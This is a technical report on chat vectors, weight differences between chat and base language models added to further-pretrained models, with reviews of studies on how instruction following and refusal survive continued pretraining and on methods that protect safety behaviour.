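# Chat vectors: restoring instruction following and refusal in further-pretrained language models by adding a weight difference

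## Base models, chat models and the weight difference between them

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A chat vector is the weights of a model trained to hold conversations minus the weights of the base model it was trained from. Adding this difference to a third model that has been trained further on a new language or a specialist subject can give that model conversational behaviour without any conversational training. The method dates from 2023 and needs only subtraction and addition. It matters for safety because developers hope to carry over the refusal of harmful requests along with other conversational behaviour.

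Traditional Chinese, the written language of Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, was the first test case for chat vectors. *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025), a report from the chip company MediaTek, says that prominent models do very well in English and Simplified Chinese but often miss the nuances of Traditional Chinese. Taiwanese groups have therefore taken the Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, and trained them on local text. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) lists an academic project (Taiwan-LLM), a manufacturer (Foxconn) and a government programme (TAIDE) among them. In *Chat Vector* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues had an English-centred base version and a chat version of Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, and wanted a chat model that worked in Traditional Chinese.

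### How a chat model comes about

Training begins with pretraining. The model receives a long text one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a character) and must predict the next one. The quantity that training lowers is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1};\,\theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x$ for a text from the training collection and $x_i$ for the token at position $i$. The sum grows when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next, and training shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. A model with this training alone is a base model. It writes fluently, but it has no particular tendency to answer. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

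Two further kinds of training turn a base model into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. In preference training, the developer trains it using judgements of which of two answers is better. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict people's judgements, then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. A newer form, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a reward model. Meta made Llama 2-chat by applying supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to Llama 2.

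One behaviour that this later training instils is refusal, in which the model declines a harmful request. For example, Huang and colleagues asked several models, in Chinese, how to get each new password in a bank system that keeps changing its passwords. One model with no preference training suggested brute-force and dictionary attacks. Another, to which they had added the chat vector, replied that it could not help, because the law protects bank passwords.

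The team's own contribution is continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on next-token prediction with new text. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports, academic abstracts and similar sources. MediaTek used about 900 gigabytes of text for Breeze 2, and training the version with 8 billion weights took 16,620 GPU-hours. The result is the adapted model, which handles the new language much better but is still a base model.

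Ordinarily the team would now repeat the supervised fine-tuning and the preference training in the new language. MediaTek repeated the supervised fine-tuning for Breeze 2. Preference training is harder to repeat because it requires human judgements in the target language and, in its older form, several large models in memory at once. The team also can't reuse Meta's data. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* that the developers of Llama and Qwen (Alibaba's open models) do not share their fine-tuning datasets, and that Llama 3's chat version drew on 10 million hand-annotated examples. The team could instead continue pretraining from the chat model rather than the base model, but the model would then lose much of its chat ability. The team can, however, download the weights of both Meta's chat model and the base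 model it was trained from.

### The two equations

Huang and colleagues subtract one from the other. With $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the base model's weights and $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ for the chat model's, the chat vector $\tau$ is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

and the new model is the adapted model plus that difference:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{adapted}} + \tau$$

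The subtraction and the addition are both done weight by weight. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the chat model, and continued pretraining on Chinese has moved the base model's weight to 0.46. The chat vector's entry for that weight is 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03, and the new model's weight is 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49. The method repeats this calculation for all 13 billion weights, with no further training and no Chinese conversation data.

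Four models are involved, and they usually sit in two different places.

| Model | In the Traditional Chinese case | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 13B | The original developer, and anyone who downloads it |
| Chat model | Llama 2-chat 13B | The original developer, and anyone who downloads it |
| Adapted model | Llama 2 13B after continued pretraining on Traditional Chinese | The team doing the adaptation |
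| New model | The adapted model plus the chat vector | The team doing the adaptation |

The base model and the chat model together form the donor pair. Jindal and colleagues name the dependence on this pair as a major limitation: if a developer releases only one of the two, nobody outside can compute the difference, and the team is back to a full round of fine-tuning. The adapted model must also descend from the same base model. Substituting the first equation into the second and rearranging shows why one would want this:

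$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{adapted}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The new model is the base model plus two weight changes, one from training on Chinese text and one from chat training, both measured from that same base model. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) defines such sums only for differences that originate from the same pretrained weights, although the arithmetic can be done on any models with the same weight layout. Whether the two changes keep their effects when added together has to be tested, and the reasons to expect that they do come from how little fine-tuning changes a large model's weights.

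Practitioners often multiply the chat vector by a number, called the strength, before adding it. A strength of 1 adds the vector unchanged. The Japanese company rinna used a strength of 0.5 for *Llama 3 Youko 8B Instruct*. It subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 3 8B from those of Llama 3 8B Instruct and added half the difference to a Llama 3 model that it had already pretrained further on Japanese and put through supervised fine-tuning. It then applied direct preference optimisation. So rinna used the chat vector alongside other post-training methods, whereas Huang and colleagues had proposed it chiefly as a replacement for the training stages after pretraining.

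### Where the idea came from, and its other names

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) used the same subtraction before it was applied to chat models. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, they defined a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. To reduce toxic output, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. They also added task vectors to combine abilities. For image classifiers, adding the vectors for two tasks gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. They introduced the multiplier that this report calls strength, and chose its value by testing on held-out data.

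Their experiments on analogies ("A is to B as C is to D") come closest to the chat vector. One aimed to classify Yelp reviews as favourable or unfavourable without training on labelled Yelp reviews. They took the weight change produced by training on labelled Amazon reviews, added the change produced by next-token training on raw Yelp text, and subtracted the change produced by the same training on raw Amazon text. For the middle-sized version of their model, accuracy rose from 92.3% with Amazon training alone to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on labelled Yelp data. Huang and colleagues build a Chinese chat model in a similar way, combining the changes from training on raw text in the new domain and supervised training in the old one, but they subtract nothing for the old domain.

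Huang and colleagues mainly increased the scale of this approach. Ilharco and colleagues had worked with narrow tasks and a single round of fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues treated all of Meta's chat training, including preference training, as one vector and added it to a model further pretrained on billions of tokens in another language. They describe this as replacing the sequence of continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with continued pretraining "+ chat vector". The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024.

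Others have since arrived at the same sum under other names. Jindal and colleagues, at Samsung Research, call the difference an "instruction residual". They derived it from low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on matrix for each layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. They reasoned that if fine-tuning amounts to adding a matrix, subtraction can recover that matrix. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, call the difference "ParamΔ" in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*. They apply it more widely, for instance to transfer Llama 3's chat training to the newer base model Llama 3.1, and treat continued pretraining as one of four cases. Their equation for that case is Huang's second equation in different notation. The older name, "chat vector", remains in use. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) defines it by the same subtraction,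 and *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) extends it to models trained for step-by-step reasoning. All of these methods are forms of model merging, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe as combining the parameters of several networks into one model without additional training.

### What the measures record

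Three measures carry most of the evidence on whether the method works, and each has a blind spot.

IFEval, introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tests whether a model obeys instructions that a simple program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. It has 25 kinds of instruction across 541 prompts, and results are reported as up to four percentages. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt only if the answer obeys every instruction in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. Either can be strict, judging the answer as it stands, or loose, also accepting an answer that passes once the program has removed asterisks or dropped its first or last line. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, Jindal and colleagues report 9.1% for the base model and 35.3%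 for the chat model on the prompt-level strict measure, and 19.1% and 53.4% on the instruction-level loose one. Cao and colleagues report 40.0% and 66.2% for the same two models. IFEval figures can therefore be compared within a study but hardly at all between studies. The test is also in English, and some of its instructions, such as answering entirely in capital letters, have no Chinese equivalent. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most such program-checked tests still focus on English and that checks specific to Chinese remain underexplored.

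The Vicuna benchmark has 80 questions that call for free-form answers, ten in each of eight categories. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the questions into Chinese and Korean, then grade each answer out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and use of the target language. GPT-4's own answers served as the standard, worth a full 10 points, so a high score partly reflects how closely an answer resembles what GPT-4 would have written. This probably favours the models in the study that had supervised fine-tuning, because GPT-4 had also generated most of their training examples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human graders to compare with GPT-4.

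The unsafe rate is the share of a model's answers to a set of risky prompts that a judge marks as unsafe. Huang and colleagues drew 200 prompts at random from each of seven categories in a Chinese collection called Safety Prompts, including insult, crime, physical harm and privacy, and had GPT-3.5 mark every answer as safe or unsafe and give a reason. One answer changes a category's rate by half a percentage point, so small gaps between models mean little. The rate does not measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and a model that declined every request would score zero.

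### Conversation and refusal

Huang and colleagues claim that adding the weight difference transfers both the ability to follow instructions and the alignment with human values that Meta's preference training produced. The claim about instruction following has more support. Jindal and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both tested instruction following, knowledge and reasoning, and Cao and colleagues also tested programming and the use of software tools, but neither group's benchmarks include a test of refusal. A failure to refuse is also harder to notice than a failure to converse, because it appears only when someone asks for something harmful.

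Another reason for doubt is that the chat model used to compute the vector may itself refuse less reliably in some languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) gives results for the smallest Llama 3.2 model on the same 313 harmful prompts in several languages. A judge model marked 6 of its answers unsafe in English, 61 in Chinese and 149 in Japanese. This was the model as its developer released it, with no continued pretraining or weight arithmetic. A vector computed from a chat model with such uneven refusal may transfer less refusal in the languages for which people most want the method. The rest of this report examines whether refusal transfers as reliably as conversational ability.

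## Choosing which model to pretrain further

A team with a base model, its chat version and raw text can adapt a model in three ways. The simplest is to continue pretraining from the chat model and hope that its conversational behaviour survives. The chat vector method continues pretraining from the base model, then adds the weight difference between the original chat and base models. Some newer methods start from the chat model but freeze part of it, or restrict how its weights may change, so that training on new text does less damage. The team has to choose before training, and correcting a wrong choice takes a lot of computing.

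### A comparison on news text

Jindal and colleagues make the most direct comparison between pretraining the chat model and adding a chat vector to the pretrained base model. They scraped about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, so that the text would be new to the models. They then trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B separately on 100 million, 500 million and one billion tokens of it. They computed the chat vector from the two original models and added it to each adapted base model.

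The table gives scores on IFEval (the instruction-level loose measure) and two sets of scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One GSM8K score counts any correct final number, and the strict one counts only those the model writes in the prescribed format.

| Measure (%) | News tokens | Base model | Chat model | Base model plus chat vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | none | 19.06 | 53.36 | same as chat model |
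| | 100 million | 17.75 | 45.68 | 57.67 |
| | 500 million | 19.30 | 45.32 | 56.47 |
| | 1 billion | 20.14 | 41.01 | 57.79 |
| GSM8K | none | 49.58 | 75.06 | same as chat model |
| | 100 million | 48.14 | 69.22 | 74.83 |
| | 500 million | 47.54 | 68.08 | 73.92 |
| | 1 billion | 47.08 | 68.01 | 73.16 |
| GSM8K, strict format | none | 49.20 | 74.98 | same as chat model |
| | 100 million | 34.04 | 65.35 | 46.93 |
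| | 500 million | 36.62 | 59.74 | 55.27 |
| | 1 billion | 39.04 | 55.42 | 49.51 |

On IFEval, the chat model lost 12 points over a billion tokens of further pretraining, mostly within the first 100 million. The adapted base model with the chat vector scored higher than the original chat model at every amount of text. Averaged over all the benchmarks in the study, the chat model fell from 62.9 to 58.0, while the models with the chat vector stayed between 63.1 and 63.3. The chat vector therefore brought the adapted model back to about the level of Meta's original chat model, and its advantage over further pretraining the chat model grew mostly because the chat model kept getting worse.

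On the strict GSM8K score, however, the chat vector route scored below the further-pretrained chat model at all three amounts of text, by 18 points at 100 million tokens and by 4 to 6 points at the two larger amounts. The base model's scores suggest why. Training on news barely changed how often the base model reached the right number, but it cut the strict score from 49 to 34. The base model apparently became worse at copying the answer format from the worked examples in the prompt, and the chat vector repaired only part of this. The resulting model still solves the problems about as often as the original chat model, but a program that expects the answer in a fixed place would miss many of its correct answers.

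None of the experiment's nine benchmarks covers the news, so they measure what the models kept but not what they learned. The experiment also used only a billion tokens, about a third of the 3.1 billion that Huang and colleagues used. Jindal and colleagues add that results varied noticeably for models with around 1.5 billion weights and that they don't know whether the method works for smaller ones. *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, an abstract at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that the same "instruction residuals" preserve alignment in Llama and Qwen models after up to a billion tokens. It is probably a later version of the same work and not an independent confirmation, since the term, the model families and the amount of text all match.

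Huang and colleagues provide independent support in a different language. They continued pretraining both Llama 2-chat and the Llama 2 base model on Traditional Chinese, then applied supervised fine-tuning. Llama 2-chat did better than the base model, so some of its chat ability had survived. However, it did worse than the base model plus chat vector and had a higher unsafe rate in most categories. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, also found that continued pretraining damaged a chat model's output format, knowledge and reliability, and that repetition was the hardest problem to avoid.

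### Why raw text wears away chat behaviour

Continued pretraining changes the same weights that chat training adjusted, and its loss has no term for answering questions or declining harmful requests. Training therefore makes small weight changes that improve the prediction of news text even if they also make the model slightly less likely to follow instructions. These changes add up over hundreds of millions of tokens.

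The format of the text makes this worse. Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where a turn begins and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Raw text has no such roles, so teams normally drop the template during continued pretraining. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* that training a chat model on text without the template risks corrupting the abilities that the template normally brings out.

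If that is right, putting the new text into a conversational format should help. *IKnow* (2025) tried this by rewriting the pretraining task as instructions and responses. It reported promising gains, but tested only question answering, on models with at most 3 billion weights.

Refusal may be especially easy to overwrite. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Half of its answers to the harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening among its answers to the harmless prompts appeared about 1% of the time. They then trained a model to answer harmful prompts with either one fixed refusal or one fixed sentence unrelated to the prompt, and it learned each within about 100 training steps. When they trained it on refusals written for each request, it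 never collapsed onto a single output, and the training signal at its output layer was about an eighth as strong (7.3 against 58.6).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stock refusal is a narrow habit, poorly connected to the rest of the model's language, so a model learns and loses it quickly. They measured the training signal on only four prompts, and they acknowledge that this measurement cannot separate the effect of tying a refusal to the request from the effect of the refusal's length. The experiments on how long refusal lasts are stronger evidence.

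### How much safety further training removes

Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 harmless instructions. A judge model scored answers to harmful prompts from 1 to 5, and they counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. For Llama 3 8B trained on stock refusals, the share of harmful answers rose from 42% after the first stage to 80% after the second. When the responses to harmful instructions instead explained what was wrong with each request, the share rose from 35% to 61%.

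A second experiment used direct preference optimisation, again followed by harmless supervised fine-tuning. The unsafe rate of Mistral 7B Instruct, an open chat model, was 0.06% after preference training and 75% after the harmless fine-tuning. So a very low unsafe rate just after safety training is weak evidence that refusal will survive the next round of training. However, the safety training in this study was light compared with a large developer's, so the figures may overstate how fast a commercial chat model stops refusing.

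An older study, *TRACE* (2023), suggests the opposite. It trained the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2-chat on a series of ordinary supervised tasks, and instruction following declined markedly under all three training methods. It also compared the safety of answers from before and after training and rated most pairs a tie. But a model can lose much of its tendency to refuse and still tie on most prompts if few of them are likely to draw out harmful answers.

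Both of these studies used supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to continued pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless instructions trains a model to comply with almost everything it is asked. Raw text contains no requests, so training on it should weaken refusal less directly. The best evidence comes from a 2025 study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who trained chat models on raw text and then tested their safety in English. With no weights protected, the safety score of a 7-billion-weight model fell from 85.1 to 79.7, and that of a 13-billion-weight model from 82.1 to 73.7. These losses are real but much smaller than those in instruction following in the same experiment, where the smaller model's strict IFEval score fell from 67.5 to 45.6.

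Base models also lose some abilities in continued pretraining. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared Qwen base models with versions further pretrained on programming or mathematics. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before this training and wrongly after it, and subtracted the number expected from guessing. The losses were low to moderate (they call 10% to 20% moderate) and slightly smaller in larger models. In a manual check, a model further pretrained on programming answered a question about who had been president of the United States, then went on to write computer code. Starting from the base model therefore avoids exposing the chat training to the new text, but the model can still lose other abilities.

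### The case for starting from the chat model

Several developers release a chat model without its base model, so a team adapting one of these models has to pretrain the chat model further and cannot use a chat vector. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) gives Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4 and LG's EXAONE-3.5 as examples. Microsoft gave safety as its reason for not releasing the base models.

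ElChat pretrains the chat model directly and then repairs it. It adds tokens for the new language to the model's vocabulary and trains on raw text, changing only the input and output layers and the top two and bottom two layers between them. It then merges those top and bottom layers with the same layers of the original chat model, using a weighted average that follows a curve instead of a straight line. Finally, it restores the original weights for the chat template's special markers, which training on raw text may have damaged.

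ElChat was better than the chat vector at conversation, instruction following and English tasks in tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. On safety and on tasks in the new languages the two methods were close, but ElChat improved on the original chat model more consistently. This appears to contradict Jindal and colleagues, but they trained the chat model and made no changes afterwards, whereas ElChat changes only a few layers and then pulls the model back towards the original by merging the two. I would not rely on merging alone to prevent forgetting, since Harmon and colleagues found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting in the models they examined.

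The strongest evidence for starting from the chat model comes from experiments in Basque. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 17 variants of Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the starting model (base, base after continued pretraining on Basque, or chat) and the training data (Basque text, English instructions, Basque instructions, or a mixture). About 1,680 Basque speakers then typed in prompts and chose between two models' answers, making 12,890 judgements in total. Variants that started from the chat model did better than those that started from the base model.

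Unlike plain continued pretraining, their best variants trained on raw Basque text and instructions at the same time. The team sampled the instructions, a million English examples, from Llama 3.1's own chat model. Mixing in such examples probably prevents much of the forgetting, since the loss then includes a term for answering well. The study shows that the chat model is the better starting point for this kind of mixed training. None of the variants used a chat vector, so whether mixed training beats a chat vector remains open.

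### Protecting part of the chat model

Source-Shielded Updates, a three-step method from the 2025 paper by Yamaguchi and colleagues, identifies the weights that chat behaviour depends on and freezes them before training.

1. Score the weights. The team runs 500 examples of English instruction data through the chat model. Each weight's score is its size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives, $s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$, so a large weight that rarely receives a signal scores low.
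2. Freeze whole columns. In a weight matrix, column $j$ holds all the weights that act on input feature $j$. The team adds up the scores in each column, $S_j = \sum_i s_{ij}$, and freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals.
3. Continue pretraining on raw text in the new language. The update is $\theta_{ij} \leftarrow \theta_{ij} - \eta\, b_{ij}\, \nabla_{\theta_{ij}} L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the next-token loss, and $b_{ij}$ is 0 for a frozen weight and 1 for any other. The input and output layers stay trainable.

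Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on the chat versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models with fully documented training data. They used 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. The table gives averages over the five languages for the model with 7 billion weights. The translation score measures how much the model's translation from English into the new language overlaps with a reference translation.

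| Method | IFEval, strict (%) | English safety | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 67.5 | 85.1 | 20.1 |
| Continued pretraining, nothing frozen | 45.6 | 79.7 | 30.7 |
| AdaLoRA (trains small added matrices) | 66.9 | 82.4 | 19.9 |
| HFT (freezes half the weights, chosen at random) | 62.1 | 82.6 | 29.8 |
| GMT (drops the smaller updates during training) | 52.8 | 79.5 | 30.9 |
| Source-Shielded Updates | 66.9 | 85.0 | 31.0 |

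AdaLoRA kept the chat behaviour but learned almost nothing of the new languages. Models trained with Source-Shielded Updates kept nearly all of their safety score and translated as well as models trained with nothing frozen. The safety score of the 13-billion-weight model fell from 82.1 to 80.5 with Source-Shielded Updates, and to 73.7 with nothing frozen. Source-Shielded Updates did lose some conversational quality. The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, fell from 32.6% to 27.0%.

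Freezing whole columns was essential. In a test on Igbo, freezing individual weights instead gave an IFEval score of 45.7, compared with 67.0 for columns. The team recommends freezing 60% or more if keeping the original abilities matters most, and less than 40% if learning the new language matters most. The instruction data doesn't have to be the developer's own, since a public dataset worked about as well. With only 20 million tokens of Igbo, even the unprotected model kept an IFEval score of 64.5, so protection matters less when there is little text.

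The safety test was in English, so these results don't show whether the models refuse harmful requests in Igbo or Nepali. The comparison also leaves out the chat vector. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that methods for repairing a model after training largely fail to prevent forgetting, but they did not compare any such method with their own in the main experiment.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) deals with a different situation, in which a team adapts one chat model to several subjects in turn. The paper used low-rank adaptation and supervised fine-tuning, with 5,000 examples each from medicine, law and programming. Its method restricts the directions in which the added weights can change.

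1. Find the directions that matter for safety. The team takes 500 examples, some of them harmful prompts with refusals and the others harmless prompts with helpful answers. It measures how strongly changes to the added weights affect the probability of those answers, and keeps the few directions that account for 90% of the effect. On average about eight per layer were enough.
2. Train on the new subject with those directions removed. If $g$ is the gradient, the update that training would otherwise make, and the columns of $V$ are the safety directions, training uses $(I - VV^\top)g$. The method relaxes this in layers that matter less for safety, and adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to the safety examples.
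3. Check refusal before moving on. The team tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original level, it trains briefly on a mixture of safety and subject data. It then recomputes the safety directions and starts on the next subject.

Without protection, the safety score of Llama 2-chat 7B fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after training on medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming. With SafeAnchor it ended at 85.2, and performance on the three subjects was only 1.3 points lower than without protection. SafeGrad, the best existing method, removes the parts of each update that conflict with safety, and with it the score ended at 67.4. Mixing 10% safety examples into the training data gave 64.8. After Guo and colleagues added finance and science to the series, the unprotected model scored 24.9 and the model with SafeAnchor scored 81.6.

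The safety score averages refusal of harmful prompts, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so even a complete loss of refusal could lower it by at most 33 points. The unprotected model lost 48, so truthfulness or bias must have worsened as well. The study used fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, so it is not evidence that the method would work for continued pretraining on hundreds of millions of tokens.

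### Which option suits which team

The chat vector suits a team that has only raw text, at least hundreds of millions of tokens of it, and a model whose developer released both the base and chat versions. It is also the only one of the three options open to a team that has already pretrained the base model further. The evidence covers models of about 8 to 13 billion weights. A team that uses it should check output formats as well as IFEval scores, because the strict GSM8K results show that a model can pass one check and fail the other.

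Pretraining the chat model directly makes sense when the developer has not released the base model, when only tens of millions of tokens are available, or when the team can mix instruction examples into the raw text, as the Basque group did. It is the worst option when the team has only a large amount of raw text, although merging the result with the original chat model, as in ElChat, can recover part of what is lost.

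Protecting weights is the best choice when the team must keep the chat model's English safety behaviour, can modify its training code and has not yet begun training. Source-Shielded Updates fits continued pretraining on a new language, and SafeAnchor fits a series of supervised fine-tuning rounds. Neither study gives a reason to prefer protection over the chat vector for refusal in the new language, so a team that cares about this would have to test both.

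## Why adding the difference can work, and when it should not

Adding a chat vector to a further-pretrained model always produces a model, but the result can be useless. Whether the addition works depends on how the weight changes from further pretraining and chat tuning interact, and a short calculation shows where they do.

### When the effects of two changes add up

Let $\theta$ be the base model's weights, $\delta$ the change that continued pretraining made to them, and $\tau$ the chat vector. The adapted model is then $\theta+\delta$, the chat model $\theta+\tau$ and the new model $\theta+\delta+\tau$. Let $f$ be any score that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the average log-probability that a model gives to a set of good answers. For a small change $v$, the standard second-order approximation is

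$$f(\theta+v)\approx f(\theta)+g^\top v+\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top Hv$$

The vector $g$ holds the slope of $f$ for each weight. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, one for each pair of weights, and each of them measures how much changing one weight alters the effect of changing the other. Setting $v=\delta+\tau$ gives

$$f(\theta+\delta+\tau)\approx f(\theta)+g^\top\delta+g^\top\tau+\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\tau^\top H\tau+\delta^\top H\tau$$

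Every term except the last also appears in the approximation of $f(\theta+\delta)$ or $f(\theta+\tau)$, so the expression reduces to

$$f(\theta+\delta+\tau)\approx f(\theta+\delta)+f(\theta+\tau)-f(\theta)+\delta^\top H\tau$$

The first three terms are the scores of models the team already has. The last term is the interaction between the two changes. The method works when this interaction is small, because the chat vector then improves the adapted model by about as much as it improved the base model, and the effect of continued pretraining is preserved.

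The interaction can be seen in a network with two layers of one weight each, which multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. With both weights at 1 and an input of 1, the output is 1. Raising only $a$ to 1.5 gives 1.5, and raising only $b$ to 1.2 gives 1.2, so the formula without its last term predicts 1.5 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.7 for both changes. The true output is 1.8, and the 0.1 difference is the interaction, 0.5 × 0.2. If both weights rise to 3, the prediction is 5 and the true output is 9. Large models contain many such multiplications in sequence, so a change in one layer interacts with a change in another.

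The interaction can be no larger than $\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert\lVert\tau\rVert$, where $\lambda$ is the strongest curvature in $H$ and double bars denote vector length. This limit is proportional to the size of each change, so small changes are safer. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the changes grow, because it leaves out third-order and higher terms.

The accuracy of the formula's predictions also depends on how performance is scored. Suppose that answering a question in Chinese requires a model both to understand it and to answer instead of rambling. The base model understands 30% of questions and answers 20% of those it understands, so it succeeds on 6%. The adapted model understands 90% and still answers 20% of those, so it succeeds on 18%. The chat model understands 30% but answers 90% of those, so it succeeds on 27%. A model with both improvements would succeed on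 81%, but adding percentages predicts 18 + 27 − 6 = 39%. On a logarithmic scale the prediction is exact, since 0.18 × 0.27 / 0.06 = 0.81. The formula is therefore better suited to log-probabilities than to benchmark percentages, and a wrong prediction on a benchmark doesn't always mean that the two changes conflict.

Each score also has its own $H$, so a small interaction for English instruction following is not evidence of a small one for refusal in Chinese. Even with no interaction, the chat vector would add only as much refusal on Chinese prompts as it added to the base model on the same prompts, which may be little.

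### Why the two models need a shared ancestor

The calculation measures both changes from the weights $\theta$, the shared starting point of the adapted model and the chat model. Without a shared starting point, there is no reason to expect the chat vector's entries to match the weights they are added to.

The mismatch arises because the order of units inside a neural network is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections to the next layer, does not change the function the network computes. Song and Zheng count $(n!)^L$ such rearrangements for a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units. Two separately trained networks will almost certainly end up with different orders, so a weight that helps to detect questions in one may do something unrelated in the other. Fine-tuning and continued pretraining start from units that already have roles, and usually leave those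 roles in place.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tested adding weight differences between models without a shared ancestor. They used two versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They fine-tuned the first on four image-classification tasks and added each weight difference to the second. Accuracy fell on all four tasks, by 22.0 points on photographs of house numbers, 7.6 on satellite images, 5.4 on traffic signs and 0.2 on textures. On a separate test of general ability, it fell by up to 16.5 points.

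They then reordered the entries of each difference to match the units of the second version as well as possible. Adding the reordered differences now raised accuracy on the four tasks by 0.2 to 5.0 points. The fine-tuned first version scored above 95% on three of the tasks, where the second version started between 43% and 49%. These gains help confirm that unit order is part of the problem, but reordering recovers at most about a tenth of the missing accuracy.

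Later methods use some data from the task. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, compute a few gradients on the new model and use their signs to filter the difference before adding it. This consistently beat plain addition and fine-tuning on a few examples. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports that existing transfer methods still performed significantly worse than direct fine-tuning. A team whose adapted model shares no ancestor with any available chat model should plan on fine-tuning.

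Researchers often explain the importance of a shared ancestor through linear mode connectivity. Imagine moving in a straight line from one model's weights to another's, changing every weight in proportion. The two models are linearly connected if the loss never rises much above that of the worse one along the way. The largest rise is the loss barrier:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big)-\max\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1),\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)$$

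Song and Zheng call shared pretrained weights the most important factor for strong connectivity between language models. Under a limit they give, the loss at the midpoint of the line between two models' weights exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between the models. Models that have moved less from their ancestor are closer together, so the limit is tighter.

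A low barrier between the adapted model and the chat model is encouraging, but it does not establish that the full sum will work. The midpoint of the line between them is $\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\tau$, which contains half of each change. The new model, $\theta+\delta+\tau$, contains all of both and lies off that line. Its interaction term is four times as large as at the midpoint.

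### A shared ancestor is not enough

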